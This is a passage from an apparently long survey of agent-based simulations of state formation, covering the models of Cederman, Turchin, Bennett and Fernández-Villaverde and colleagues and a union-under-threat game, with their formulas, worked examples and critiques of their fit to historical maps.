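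### The number and size of states

All these models turn many small states into a few large ones. Europe went through a similar change, from about 500 independent units at the start of the modern period to some 20 in the twentieth century. However, the modeller partly chooses how many states remain in the simulations, so these numbers are not predictions. Cederman used a threshold of 2.2 in the model of nations because it quickly gave a stable world with a moderate number of states. In the draft on war sizes, the first 500 steps needed precise tuning to leave enough states for the experiment.

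The direction in which the number of states changes is more informative, but in the 2001 draft the threshold's effect on it depends on the stage. Cederman notes that too high a threshold in the first stage would leave too few states, because the growing ones would compete less, which agrees with the 1997 finding. Yet lowering the threshold later, once 66 states had formed, reduced the number to six.

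Making attack easier can therefore have opposite effects depending on when it happens. Early on, it lets many predators grow and check one another. In a world that has already settled, it reopens conflicts that had ended because neither side was strong enough to win. Lazer's doubt about applying the 1997 result to existing great powers therefore seems well founded. The evidence isn't decisive, because the threshold fell for some states before others, and this uneven adoption might have caused part of the decline. Giving the technology to all 66 states at once would separate the effect of easier attack from that of uneven adoption.

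Cederman also tried strictly defensive alliances in the 2001 model. They calmed the system and prevented large wars, and he does not mention one state taking over the whole system. These experiments were preliminary, but they too suggest that protection may do less harm when it begins after several large states have formed.

Cederman's 2008 lecture compares the sizes of real and simulated states. Real state sizes roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. The typical state was about twice as large in 1998 as in 1815. In a simulation with nationalism, sizes followed the same kind of distribution, but the typical state became somewhat smaller after nationalism began.

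The simulated states were also much closer in size than real ones. In 1815, a state one standard deviation above the typical size was about ten times as large as the typical state, whereas in the simulation it was at most about twice as large. Similar states are easier to keep in balance when attacks depend on the ratio of strength, since few of them have a neighbour less than half as strong. In reality, very large states border very small ones, many of which have survived for generations although a neighbour could easily have conquered them. Under Geosim's rules, relative strength cannot explain their survival, because a state with a large advantage on a shared border almost always attacks.

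## 2006–2019: Turchin's model of military technology and large empires

In most of the models so far, a state that gains land gains strength, and it stays united unless a province rebels or loses contact with the capital. Peter Turchin, who came to history from evolutionary biology, wanted to explain how large states stay united at all. In his 2006 book *War and Peace and War*, he argued that empires grow out of a people's capacity for collective action, and that this capacity is greatest where people have to band together against an enemy.

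Turchin had already tried out the idea in a 2003 simulation, which Bennett describes in *Repeated Demographic-Structural Crises Propel the Spread of Large-scale Agrarian States* (2016). Solidarity rose in an empire's border regions and fell in its interior, and the empire splintered when its combined solidarity dropped below a threshold. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2009) recast the argument in terms of natural selection between groups and asked whether societies would keep growing until one covered the globe. The chiefdom model in *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* followed in 2010. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) then replaced the abstract grid with a map of Africa and Eurasia and compared the results with 3,000 years of history.

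### Costly institutions

According to Turchin and colleagues, large societies depend on "ultrasocial" norms and institutions, which allow millions of unrelated people to cooperate. Their examples include professional bureaucracies, formal education, universal religions and a general willingness to trust strangers. All of these have disadvantages. For instance, an ethnic group that trusts outsiders can be exploited by a group that helps only its own members.

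These institutions benefit the state as a whole, while its parts bear the burden of maintaining them. A province that has broken away has little use for schools that trained imperial officials. Such institutions therefore tend to decay after a collapse, as they did in parts of western Europe after the fall of Rome. They last only if something favours the societies that have them. War can do this, because a society that coordinates more people tends to defeat and absorb its rivals.

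If so, institutions should spread fastest where war is most intense. Turchin and colleagues point to the Eurasian steppe, the belt of grassland where horse-riding nomads lived. Chariots, mounted archery and heavy cavalry spread from there to nearby farming states and later to more distant ones. The theory therefore predicts that large states appear first near the steppe.

### The rules

The map consists of squares nominally 100 km wide. Each square is desert, steppe or farmland and has an average elevation. Only farming squares can attack or change hands, and farmland expands during a run as it did historically. At the start, every farming square is an independent state.

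Each square has a list of institutions and a list of military technologies, and each item is either present or absent. Squares beside the steppe start with all the technologies, which then spread from neighbour to neighbour and never disappear. Institutions arise by chance at a low rate, μ₀₁, and disappear at a much higher rate, μ₁₀. Without war, the average share of institutions present would settle at

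μ₀₁ / (μ₀₁ + μ₁₀)

which is about 1 per cent if losses are a hundred times as likely as gains.

In each step, every border square gets one chance to attack in a random direction, and coastal squares can also attack across a limited stretch of sea. The power of a state is

power = 1 + βUS

where S is its number of squares, U the average number of institutions per square and β the weight of institutions in war. A defender also gets a bonus that rises with the elevation of the square under attack. If the attacker has power A and the defender D, the attacker takes the square with probability

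(A − D) / (A + D)

and always fails if this is negative. A weaker state therefore never wins. A state twice as strong as its opponent wins one attack in three, compared with two in three at fair odds.

After a conquest, the victor's culture may replace that of the conquered square. Turchin and colleagues call this ethnocide, a term that here covers religious conversion and assimilation as well as expulsion and killing. Its probability is

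ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min)M − γ₁E

where M is the share of military technologies that the attacking square has, E is the elevation of the conquered square in kilometres, and γ₁ measures how far high ground protects the local culture. If replacement happens, the conquered square copies the attacking square's whole list of institutions, including the gaps.

Finally, each state dissolves into single squares with probability

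δ₀ + δ_s S − δ_a U

so size makes break-up more likely and institutions make it less likely.

In Turchin's model, military technology only makes the winner's culture more likely to replace the loser's. It doesn't affect who wins a battle, because the formula for conquest doesn't include it. "Intense" war in this model means war that eliminates cultures.

In the power formula, U times S is the total number of institutions in the state, so a conquered square adds nothing to the state's power unless it already has institutions or copies some from the conqueror. In the models of Cederman and others, by contrast, new land brings in income whatever its people are like.

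### One frontier square

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten institutions are possible, β is 1, and the probability of replacement rises from 0.1 with no military technology to 0.9 with all of it. The probability of break-up is 0.05 + 0.02S − 0.05U. A lowland farming square beside the steppe has every technology but no institutions. It borders a state of four squares with six institutions between them.

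1. **Conquest.** The neighbour attacks with a power of 7 against 1, which gives it a 75 per cent chance. It wins.
2. **Replacement.** The attacking square also borders the steppe and has every technology, so the chance of replacement is 90 per cent. The frontier square copies the attacker's two institutions. The state now has five squares, eight institutions and a power of 9.
3. **Decay.** Each institution could now disappear, but in this step none does.
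4. **Break-up.** The state's chance of dissolving has risen from 5.5 to 7 per cent. Some steps later it does dissolve, and the frontier square is independent again.

The square still has two institutions, which give it a power of 3, so it is stronger than it was at the start. It now wins half of its attacks against a lowland neighbour with no institutions. A region that has belonged to an empire can therefore produce another more easily, as long as its institutions haven't decayed.

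Conquest without replacement makes a state larger and more likely to dissolve, but no more powerful. If replacement had failed in the second step, for example, the state would have had five squares but still only six institutions. Its power would have stayed at 7, while its chance of dissolving would have risen to 9 per cent.

### Why no empire is final

With these invented numbers, a state is certain to dissolve once it reaches 48 squares if it has no institutions, or 73 if it has all ten in every square. An empire covering all 2,647 farming squares on the real map would therefore last only one step.

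With other parameter values, a universal empire could last much longer, but the model's rules would still weaken it. It has no enemies left, so war can no longer spread institutions, and they are lost by chance faster than they are gained. As U falls, the risk of break-up rises, and the empire eventually dissolves if δ₀ and δ_s are large enough to outweigh the few institutions that remain. This resembles the balance between absorption and break-up in the first section, except that here unification itself leads to the loss of the institutions that hold the state together.

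In the model, large states keep forming and dissolving, more often in some regions than in others, so the number of states at the end of a run is much less informative than in EARTH or Geosim. Turchin and colleagues measured how often each part of the map belonged to a large state.

### The test against historical maps

Turchin and colleagues used historical atlases and other sources to map all states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres in every century from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They counted how often each farming square fell inside one of these states, a measure they call imperial density, and averaged the same measure over 20 simulation runs. They did this separately for three eras of a thousand years each, so the 2,647 squares gave 7,941 comparisons between history and the simulation.

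The simulated empires first cluster in Mesopotamia, Egypt and north China, as the real ones did. Later they appear around the central Mediterranean and in western Europe, north India and south China, and later still in northern Europe, Japan, south-east Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

Overall, the model accounts for 65 per cent of the variation in imperial density (R² = 0.65). R² would be 1 if the simulated densities lined up perfectly with the historical ones and 0 if there were no linear relation between them. It measures whether large states are common in the right places and eras, but not how many states exist at one time or whether any simulated empire looks like a real one.

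Turchin and colleagues then switched off parts of the model:

| Version | 1500–500 BCE | 500 BCE–500 CE | 500–1500 CE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Elevation has no effect | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Technology has no effect on replacement | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Technology starts in random places | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The last row rules out the possibility that the shape of the continents produces the match by itself. But a low R² shows only that large states arose in the wrong places. If replacement were equally likely everywhere, empires might be rare or common all over the map, and the fit would be poor in both cases. These experiments therefore support the claim that the steppe influenced where empires formed, but they don't show that there would have been fewer empires without it.

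There are other reasons to be cautious about the 65 per cent. The model has 12 parameters, and Turchin and colleagues chose their values partly by searching for a good fit to the same maps. But only four parameters matter much, and the fit stays around 0.5 or better over a broad range of values. Neighbouring squares usually belonged to the same empires, so the 7,941 comparisons amount to far fewer independent observations. A statistical model with three variables (distance from the steppe, how long people had farmed there, and elevation) accounts for 42 per cent of the variation without simulating any wars.

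The maps may also be uneven, since they omit any large state that nobody recorded. A similar problem has arisen elsewhere in cliodynamics, the field Turchin founded to test mathematical models of history against data. In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) describe how a 2019 study in *Nature*, based on a different database, was retracted after critics found that it treated missing data as evidence of absence. Turchin and colleagues argue that errors in their maps do not favour their hypothesis, which is reasonable unless records become scarcer with distance from the steppe.

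### An independent reimplementation

Turchin wrote or co-wrote more than a third of the 127 works on cliodynamics that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed, so checks by other researchers are especially useful. In *Simulating Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*, Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019) rewrote the 2013 model from scratch, with help from Bennett and a listing of Turchin's original code. Their R² values for the three eras were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.49, at least as good as the originals. The fit may be slightly higher because they included desert squares, which can never belong to a state in the model.

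To get these results, Madge and colleagues had to depart from the published description. Following Bennett, they set ε_max to 2 instead of 1. On flat land, a square with half the military technologies is then certain to replace the culture of any square it conquers, while the published value would make the chance a little over half. They also made the range of sea attacks grow ten times more slowly. In the original code, technology spreads only in the direction of an attempted attack, although the 2013 article describes its spread as independent of war. This probably matters little as long as every square attacks in random directions.

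A second article, *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (Madge, Colavizza and colleagues 2019), tests what else the model can reproduce. Simulated imperial density, summed over time, matches the historical distribution of city populations well, with R² values between 0.5 and 0.75. Simulated attacks match recorded battles poorly across the whole map, and with R² values between about 0.1 and 0.4 in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. One reason is that squares in the same state cannot attack each other, so most simulated attacks occur where large states are rare, notably in sub-Saharan Africa, for which the data contain few battles.

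Individual runs resemble history much less than the averages do. When Madge and colleagues examined the area of the Roman Empire in the years 100 and 300, they found mostly tiny states and a few large ones, none with a recognisable shape. They attribute this to the risk of break-up, which is at least 5 per cent in every two-year step. At that rate, a state has only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting a century, even if nobody conquers it. The averages fit well because they combine many short-lived empires that tend to form in the right regions.

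The most damaging result comes from a small change in how states choose their targets. Madge and colleagues made the chance of attacking a neighbour inversely proportional to that neighbour's power. An attacker with neighbours of power 9, 3 and 1 would attack the weakest 69 per cent of the time instead of a third of the time. Large states then quickly spread over all the available land, and R² fell to 0.22, 0.39 and 0.26. Starting the technologies in random places made almost no further difference, so the steppe no longer influenced the results.

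In the 2013 model, the link between the steppe and empire depends on states attacking with almost no regard for their targets' strength. Real rulers presumably preferred weak targets when they could identify them, as EARTH's states do. New parameter values might restore part of the fit, but for now this is a serious weakness in the explanation. The result also suggests that better choice of targets can produce large states without any change in military technology.

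### Population pressure and civil war

Bennett's 2016 model covers the same map and period but has no list of institutions. Its theory of collapse comes from the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who traced revolutions to population growth and competition among elites. Each state has farmers and a class of warriors. A state of several squares can feed three times as many people per square as a state of one square, so states benefit from expanding.

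Distance limits how far a state can expand, because part of an army has to carry supplies for the rest. If each supply soldier can support s fighting soldiers over 100 km, the share of a force that can fight at a distance of d hundred kilometres is

1 / (1 + 1/s)^d

Bennett set s at 1.5 before 700 BCE and 1.95 afterwards. At 500 km, about 8 per cent of the force remains in the early period and 13 per cent in the later one. An attacker takes a square if it can bring at least 1.2 times the defender's force there.

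A state's warriors keep multiplying after it can expand no further. Once they fill 90 per cent of the places for them in any one square, the state splits into two factions, which can then fight each other. At Bennett's birth rate of 1.71 per cent a year, a warrior class that starts with half its places filled reaches this limit in about 130 years. Wars delay the split by killing warriors.

In this model, break-up helps states spread because each faction has its own centre, closer to the old border. With s at 1.5, moving the centre 300 km nearer the frontier multiplies the share of the force that can fight there by 4.6. Other things being equal, a faction with half the empire's warriors can therefore bring more than twice as much force to the same place as the undivided empire could. When Bennett prevented the early empires from collapsing, states did not spread at all.

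Bennett's model accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in imperial density, nearly as much as the 2013 model, although it includes neither nomads nor a contest between institutions. Since two different mechanisms can produce similar maps, we cannot tell from the fit alone which of them operated. Bennett's model also had the advantage of starting with three real empires (Egypt, the Hittites and Shang China), but it produced none as large as Rome, Persia or Tang China.

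Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, combined population pressure with a threat from the steppe. Nomads acquire cavalry, starting north of the Black and Caspian Seas around 1000 BCE, and extort goods from farming states within reach. The threatened states improve their military supply, which forces their neighbours to do the same. The model's fit rose to 73 per cent, and very large states now appeared after 600 BCE, but these states disappeared when Bennett removed the nomads.

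In another experiment without nomads, Bennett let military supply improve gradually for all states at the same time. States became fairly large, but they were equally powerful and none could dominate. Cederman's 2001 draft left open whether new technology reduces the number of states because it makes attack easier or because some states get it first. Bennett's result suggests that the uneven timing is the reason, although the shared improvement was also slower at first, which may account for part of the difference.

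About 30 per cent of the states in the 2022 model collapse from within, and other states conquer the rest. The largest empires all collapse from within because few rivals are strong enough to invade them, so a balance of power plays little part in ending them. Their successors typically last around 200 years before the next crisis.

Bennett concludes that institutions were apparently of secondary importance for where large states formed. But Bennett's rules assume that a state can feed three times as many people and keep its warriors cooperating until a crisis. Institutions may make both possible, so the conclusion may contradict Turchin less than it seems to. Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*, which compares hundreds of historical societies. As their theory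 predicted, social complexity, which includes institutions, grew roughly with the sixth root of population, so a society with a million times as many people is about ten times as complex. This pattern fits the claim that large societies need more institutions, but it cannot show whether the institutions came first.

After 500 CE, the 2022 model still fills Europe and south and west Asia with a few very large states, much like China, whereas many smaller states actually competed there. Bennett infers that the model is missing some difference between the regions.

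## 2020–2023: Simulating why China unified and Europe did not

Bennett's 2022 model filled Europe with a few very large states, so it lacked some factor that sets Europe apart from China. One possible factor is geography, as described in Jared Diamond's fractured-land hypothesis from the 1997 book *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. According to the hypothesis, mountains, forests and an indented coastline cut Europe into separate regions, none of them able to dominate the rest for long. China, by contrast, has a smoother coast, no large island close to its shore, and a heartland of fertile plains along two great rivers.

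The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China proper, the farming region south of the Great Wall and east of the Tibetan plateau, lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe. The hypothesis can still hold only if the position of the mountains matters more than their extent. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues tested that possibility with a simulation in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), which first appeared as a working paper in 2020.

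### The map and the rules

The model divides the world's land into 65,641 hexagonal cells with a radius of 28 km, about a day's walk. China proper has 1,415 cells and Europe, defined as the land west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste, has 1,285. Every cell starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE. A run lasts 500 five-year periods and ends in 1500 CE.

The model uses real data to assign each cell a productivity and an obstacle value. Productivity is the calories that the best local cereal could yield, counting only crops that grew on that continent before Columbus. At the start, the model reduces this figure more in cells with a smaller share of river-deposited soil, because early farmers could work such soil with simple tools. This reduction disappears by 1500. The obstacle value rises with extreme heat, extreme cold and ruggedness. Ruggedness measures how much the elevation varies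 within a cell, so a high but level plateau counts as easy ground. It adds 2 to the obstacle value of a cell more rugged than 90 per cent of the others.

In each period:

1. A cell enters a border conflict with a probability equal to its productivity divided by that of the most productive cell in the world.
2. The conflict affects only one of its sides, and more productive neighbours are more likely opponents. If one state owns both cells, nothing changes.
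3. If two states own them, they fight a war, and the winner takes the loser's cell. Many wars end without a winner.
4. Cells on a state's border may secede.

State i wins a war against state j with probability

p = Y_i / (Y_i + Y_j) × 1 / (1 + M)

where Y is the total productivity of all the cells a state owns and M is the higher obstacle value of the two cells in dispute. The first factor is the fair-odds rule from the first section, and the second is the penalty for terrain. If M is 2, two wars in three end without a conquest, however strong the attacker is.

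The sea is another obstacle. States can attack across at most 330 km of water, and such conflicts are a tenth as likely as conflicts on land. A state can use only a third of the resources it holds across the water.

A border cell secedes with a probability of 0.00001 times its obstacle value times the number of border cells in its state. A state with twice as many border cells therefore loses four times as many cells, because twice as many are at risk and each is twice as likely to secede. A single state covering all of Europe would lose about 90 cells every 250 years, while one covering China would lose about 22, because Europe's shape gives it a much longer border. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues kept these losses small so that secession would not be the main reason for Europe's division.

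### One border on a plain and in the mountains

Suppose, as an invented example, that a state with 60 units of productivity borders one with 40 on a plain with no obstacles. Under the model's rules, every war between them moves the border. The stronger state wins 60 per cent of the time and the weaker one 40 per cent, so the stronger state makes a net gain of one cell every five wars on average.

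If the same border runs through mountains with an obstacle value of 2, the stronger state wins 20 per cent of the wars and the weaker one 13 per cent. The other 67 per cent change nothing, and the stronger state now needs 15 wars to gain one cell. The penalty is the same whichever side attacks, so mountains protect a powerful state and its neighbours from each other.

Mountains also tend to be less fertile, which makes wars rarer. Suppose the two cells on the plain each have 80 per cent of the highest productivity in the world, the two in the mountains each have 20 per cent, and each cell's six neighbours are equally productive. The border between the two plain cells then moves about once every 19 years, and the border between the two mountain cells moves about once every 225 years.

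The plain is also easier to keep, because a flat cell with a mild climate never secedes under these rules. A mountain cell on the stronger state's border has an 18 per cent chance of breaking away within 500 years if that state has 100 border cells, and a 45 per cent chance if it has 300.

### One large state in the east, several in the west

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the model 30 times. They measured consolidation with the Herfindahl index, the inverse of the effective number of states by area. An index of 0.2 corresponds to five states of equal area, 0.5 to two and 1 to a single state.

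China's average index passed 0.5 after about 300 periods, around 500 CE, and approached 1 by the end of the simulation. Europe's was still about 0.2 in 1500. The state of Qin had unified the Chinese kingdoms by 221 BCE, more than seven centuries before the simulated index reached 0.5. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues defend the model's timing by noting that much of the south was then outside Chinese control, and that Yunnan, in the south-west, became part of China only in 1276.

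The difference comes from where the mountains are, not from the total amount of difficult land. China's mountains lie mostly in the south and west and leave the northern plain open, while the Alps and Pyrenees separate regions of similar size. The median obstacle value is 1.41 in China and 1.37 in Europe, so a war between two typical cells fails to move the border about 58 per cent of the time in both. Europe's median productivity is slightly higher by the end.

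An open plain helps one state pull ahead. On flat land, a state with four times its neighbour's resources gains an average of 0.6 cells per war, while two states with equal resources gain nothing from each other on average. In the simulations, a state that united the north China plain usually had enough resources to absorb the more rugged regions, where unification was slower. In Europe, several states grew at about the same rate, and none gained a decisive lead.

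In the model, Europe and south-east Asia were both divided, but into states of different sizes. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues compared only the five largest states in each region, both regions had an index of about 0.2. The leading European states grew large, while those in south-east Asia rarely had more than 100 cells because of the heat and rough terrain. India and the Middle East often produced one dominant state that did not unite the whole region. In India, such states began in the north and struggled to expand across the Deccan plateau and into the tropical south.

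Elsewhere the first results were badly wrong. Large states appeared throughout sub-Saharan Africa, and empires arose in Argentina and the eastern United States instead of Mexico and the Andes. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues got more realistic maps by delaying conquest in Africa by 150 periods, lowering the productivity of hot regions to account for disease, and making maize spread gradually through the Americas. They also made land around Cusco more fertile, because Andean farmers used bird droppings as fertiliser. They chose these corrections after seeing the errors, so the improved fit suggests possible explanations but doesn't test them.

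The finding that China united faster than Europe is more robust. It held with other data on farmland, population and temperature, and with obstacles of very different strength. It also held when states chose their opponents differently, with each cell fighting whichever neighbour offered the highest expected gain. Turchin's 2013 model, by contrast, lost most of its fit when states preferred weak targets.

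### Levelling the mountains and the farmland

A simulation can also remove the mountains or spread fertile land evenly. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tried both changes, separately and together:

| Map | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles and farmland | Nearly united by 1500 | Still divided |
| No penalty for heat or cold | Unites faster than Europe | More consolidated by 1500 than with the real obstacles |
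| No obstacles of any kind | Unites first | Catches up a few centuries later |
| Equally productive land everywhere | Almost the same as on the real map | Almost the same as on the real map |
| No obstacles and equally productive land | Unites at about the same pace as Europe | Unites at about the same pace as China |

"The Fractured-Land Hypothesis" concludes that topography is sufficient but not necessary to explain the contrast, because the pattern of farmland can also make China unite first. This holds only for the order in which the regions unite. In simulations without topographic obstacles, Europe's fragmented farmland only delays its unification, and a state from eastern Europe eventually conquers the west. With obstacles and uniform farmland, Europe stays divided until the simulation ends. Obstacles therefore matter more for lasting division, while farmland mainly affects the timing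 of unification.

The experiment without obstacles removes mountains, climate and the barriers to fighting at sea all at once, so it doesn't show which of them is responsible. It also ends secession, because a cell's chance of seceding is proportional to its obstacle value. Without secession, constant fighting eventually leaves a single winner, as in the fair-odds illustration. Removing one obstacle at a time while keeping secession at its normal rate would give a clearer answer.

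In Cederman and Girardin's model, distance can make further conquest not worth the effort, but states in the fractured-land model keep fighting whatever they stand to gain. Mountains make most of their wars inconclusive, which slows consolidation but does not create a stable peace. Europe's index rose from nearly 0 to about 0.2 in 2,500 simulated years and might have kept rising.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also extended the model to 4,000 periods and let states collapse at random into single cells. Each state had a one-in-200 chance of collapse per period, and a general crisis broke up all states about once in 1,000 periods. In the run they show, China alternated between long stretches of unity and division, as it did historically, while Europe never fully united. Leaving general crises aside, a state has a 22 per cent chance of lasting 300 periods and an 8 per cent chance of lasting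 500. Europe's division in this run may therefore depend on both slow conquest and occasional collapse, since a slowly growing empire is likely to fall apart before it can unite the continent.

The same rules of competition can therefore lead to one empire or to long-lasting division, depending on the map. Obstacles divide a region when their placement lets several states of similar strength grow behind them, whereas the same obstacle everywhere would slow all states equally. EARTH and the main versions of Cederman's models use maps without mountains or a fertile core, so they leave out this cause of division.

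### The steppe as a rival explanation

In *The Great Escape*, a review of the historian Walter Scheidel's book on Europe's division, Turchin (2020) rejects the fractured-land explanation. The flat North European Plain runs from south-western France to Russia, and armies have repeatedly crossed it to take Paris or Moscow without creating a lasting empire. China's early capital region around Xi'an, by contrast, lies behind mountains. Some Chinese historians think it became a centre of unification because it was easy to defend and a good base for attack.

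The model does not reproduce that advantage well, because its mountains hinder an army leaving the region as much as one entering it. In the version Turchin reviewed, only one of 49 simulated unifications began near Xi'an, historically the most common starting point, even though those runs gave cells near the steppe an advantage in war. Turchin attributes the historical pattern to the threat from steppe nomads, which he argues pushed farming societies on the frontier to form larger states.

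In the published version, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues lowered the steppe's obstacle values and made states from the eastern steppe fight as if they had three times their actual resources. China united slightly faster, and Europe stayed divided. When they also took account of the easily worked loess soil of north-west China, some unifications began in the plain around Xi'an or in eastern Mongolia and Manchuria. This partly answers Turchin, but the result depends in part on the extra strength given to the region he considers decisive. Obstacles and farmland may explain why China united, but not where unification usually began.

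The experiment does not really test Turchin's theory either, because it makes nomads better conquerors but has no rule that lets farmers respond to the danger by uniting or building stronger institutions. In the earlier paper *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko and two of the model's creators, Koyama and Sng, argue that a severe threat from one direction encouraged centralisation in China, while Europe faced several smaller threats and stayed fragmented. Geography and outside threats could both have contributed, and a model that reproduces the contrast without outside threats cannot rule them out.

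### Rome and the Three Kingdoms

China was united for 1,142 of the 2,132 years from 221 BCE to 1911. Tanner Greer argues in *Geography and Chinese History*, on the blog The Scholar's Stage, that China is as fractured as Europe and often split along its natural barriers. After the Han dynasty fell in 220 CE, one kingdom held the north, another the mountain-ringed Sichuan Basin, and a third the land behind the Yangtze. Greer adds that, as of about 500 CE, Europe had the longer history of unified empire.

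To see whether an early lead could last, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues started the model from the map of 250 CE, when Rome still dominated Europe and China was divided into three states. They again allowed states to collapse at random. Over time, Europe became more divided and China more united. If the simulated Roman Empire collapsed, it never returned, whereas China always began to consolidate again. This is a good answer to the claim that geography cannot explain periods when China was divided and Europe was not.

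The model does not explain how Rome arose. Raising farm productivity around the Mediterranean had little effect. Making states from Latium, the region around Rome, three times as effective in war produced larger states in Italy and the Balkans, but nothing like the Roman Empire. With both changes, the Mediterranean's index reached 0.5, though the resulting empires rarely matched Rome's borders. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues infer that Rome needed an unusual combination of advantages.

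The model may also misrepresent the sea. Turchin points out that the Mediterranean connected its shores, and that Rome depended on grain shipped from North Africa and Egypt. Neither change in the Roman experiments removed the penalties for fighting across water. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues report that the frequency of sea conflicts makes little difference to their main results, but those results concern China and Europe as a whole and leave open whether easier movement by sea would make a Mediterranean empire more common.

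### Administration, culture, alliances and chance

Greer also notes that China's periods of division became shorter over time, even though its terrain stayed the same. He attributes this to institutions and culture, because each dynasty made reunification easier for the next. The Grand Canal, which linked northern and southern China, resulted from political unity and later helped sustain it.

When a simulated state collapses, its cells become independent again and keep no common language, roads or officials, so the model cannot explain why reunification should become easier. It also leaves out religion, a shared script and administrative reform. Hui attributes much of Qin's victory to reform, but Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that rival states adopted similar reforms. That weakens reform as an explanation for Qin's victory, unless Qin carried out the reforms more thoroughly.

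The model also leaves out alliances, because planning by thousands of states would have required too much computing power. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect that adding alliances would strengthen their results. In Europe, several strong states could combine against a would-be conqueror, while in China, weaker states would have more reason to join the dominant northern power than to resist it. The argument is plausible, but in Cederman's 1997 model, defensive alliances could help the first successful conqueror by holding back its rivals. If that happened while Europe's states were still small, alliances might make Europe less divided.

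Hui objects more broadly that neither China's unification nor Europe's continued division was inevitable. In the fractured-land model, chance decides every war and the borders differ from run to run, yet China became highly centralised in all 30 runs. One reason is that each war transfers a single cell, less than 0.1 per cent of China's territory, so the effects of chance mostly cancel out over thousands of wars. In the fair-odds illustration, by contrast, a single war could decide the fate of a whole state.

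Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite the fall of the Sasanian Empire, which Arab armies conquered completely between 642 and 651, but their main model does not allow one war to transfer a whole state. The agreement between its runs therefore probably overstates how predictable China's unification was. Allowing some victories to transfer a whole state would show how much of the contrast between China and Europe remains.

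## 2017–2026: Union by agreement, and states played by language models

In nearly all the models described so far, states grow by winning wars and follow rules that the modeller wrote. Some newer simulations let states merge by agreement. Others use large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, to read a description of a state's situation and choose its next move.

### Union under threat

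McDonald and Galambos (2024), in *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation*, model three states, here the protector, the candidate and the outsider.

1. The protector may offer to merge with the candidate.
2. The candidate accepts or refuses. If it accepts, the protector's people govern the new state, set its foreign policy and tax the candidate's people more heavily than themselves.
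3. The outsider may attack the candidate, or the whole union if one has formed. The winner absorbs everyone who fought.

Taxes pay for troops, and each side's chance of victory is proportional to its strength. If all three have the same technology, the candidate values union at

U = (1 − t)L + (1 − g)(L/N)A

where L is its population, t the tax it would pay, g its ideological distance from the protector on a scale from 0 to 1, N the union's population and A the size of the union's army. The first term is what the candidate's people keep. The second is their share of the protection, which is worth less to them if the army serves aims they dislike. Peaceful independence is worth L.

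In an invented example, the candidate has 1,000 people and the protector has 3,000. The protector taxes its own people at 20 per cent and would tax the candidate's at 30 per cent, giving the union 900 troops. With an ideological distance of 0.2, union is worth 700 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 900 = 880 to the candidate. Independence is worth 1,000, so the candidate refuses union when there is no threat.

The example can be extended by adding an outsider with 600 troops that would attack the candidate, which has 200, and tax the losers at 60 per cent. The outsider has 2,000 people and an ideological distance of 0.1 from the candidate, and war losses are 2 per cent. Fighting alone is then worth only about 820 to the candidate, including its one-in-four chance of winning and taxing the outsider at 30 per cent. The candidate therefore accepts union, which lowers the outsider's chance of victory from 75 to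 40 per cent and may deter it.

McDonald and Galambos varied ideology, population, taxes and war costs to create 70,875 artificial worlds, and played the game 100 times in each with newly drawn states. Union had four possible effects:

| Effect of union | Share of games | States left | States left without union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deters an attack on the candidate | 4.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Brings economic gains, with no threat present | 1.7% | 2 | 3 |
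| Draws the protector into a war that was coming anyway | 3.0% | 1 | 2 |
| Provokes the outsider into a war | 1.6% | 1 | 3 |

Union provokes war when the outsider would tolerate a weak, friendly neighbour but not a rival that controls that neighbour's resources and foreign policy. The candidate could avoid war by staying independent, but joins because it hopes to profit from conquering the outsider. In another 9.2 per cent of games, the candidate stays independent, by choice or because the protector makes no offer, and this prevents a war. Separation prevents war about twice as often as union does.

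Union prevents war more often than it provokes war, but it never results in more states than separation would. Even when union deters an attack, the candidate loses its independence to the protector instead of risking it in a war with the outsider.

When the average loss from war rises from 1 to 9 per cent of the population, the share of games with a war falls from 44.7 to 21.2 per cent. Unions formed under threat also become rarer, because fewer states need protection. Higher taxes make these unions rarer too, since a state that can pay for its own army has less reason to join another. As average taxes rise from 5 to 35 per cent, the share of games with such a union falls from 13.7 to 5.3 per cent.

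Wider ideological differences make union more peaceful. Unions that deter an attack rise from 3.6 to 4.7 per cent, while those that provoke one fall from 2.7 to 1.0 per cent. Defeat by an ideologically distant enemy is worse, so outsiders take fewer risks, and candidates for union are less willing to submit to an ideologically distant protector for a share of the spoils.

When McDonald and Galambos made candidates ignore the threat from the outsider, peaceful union fell from 6 to 2 per cent of games. They caution that such percentages depend on how they drew the states' characteristics. They also assume that the protector always prefers union to the status quo and that no union can later dissolve.

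The rules allow only one war per game, so a game can end with one state only if it begins with a union. Each game starts with three new states, so the model cannot show whether unions would accumulate until one state was left. A modeller could test this by putting the same choices into a world like EARTH and letting the surviving states continue playing.

### Power without territory

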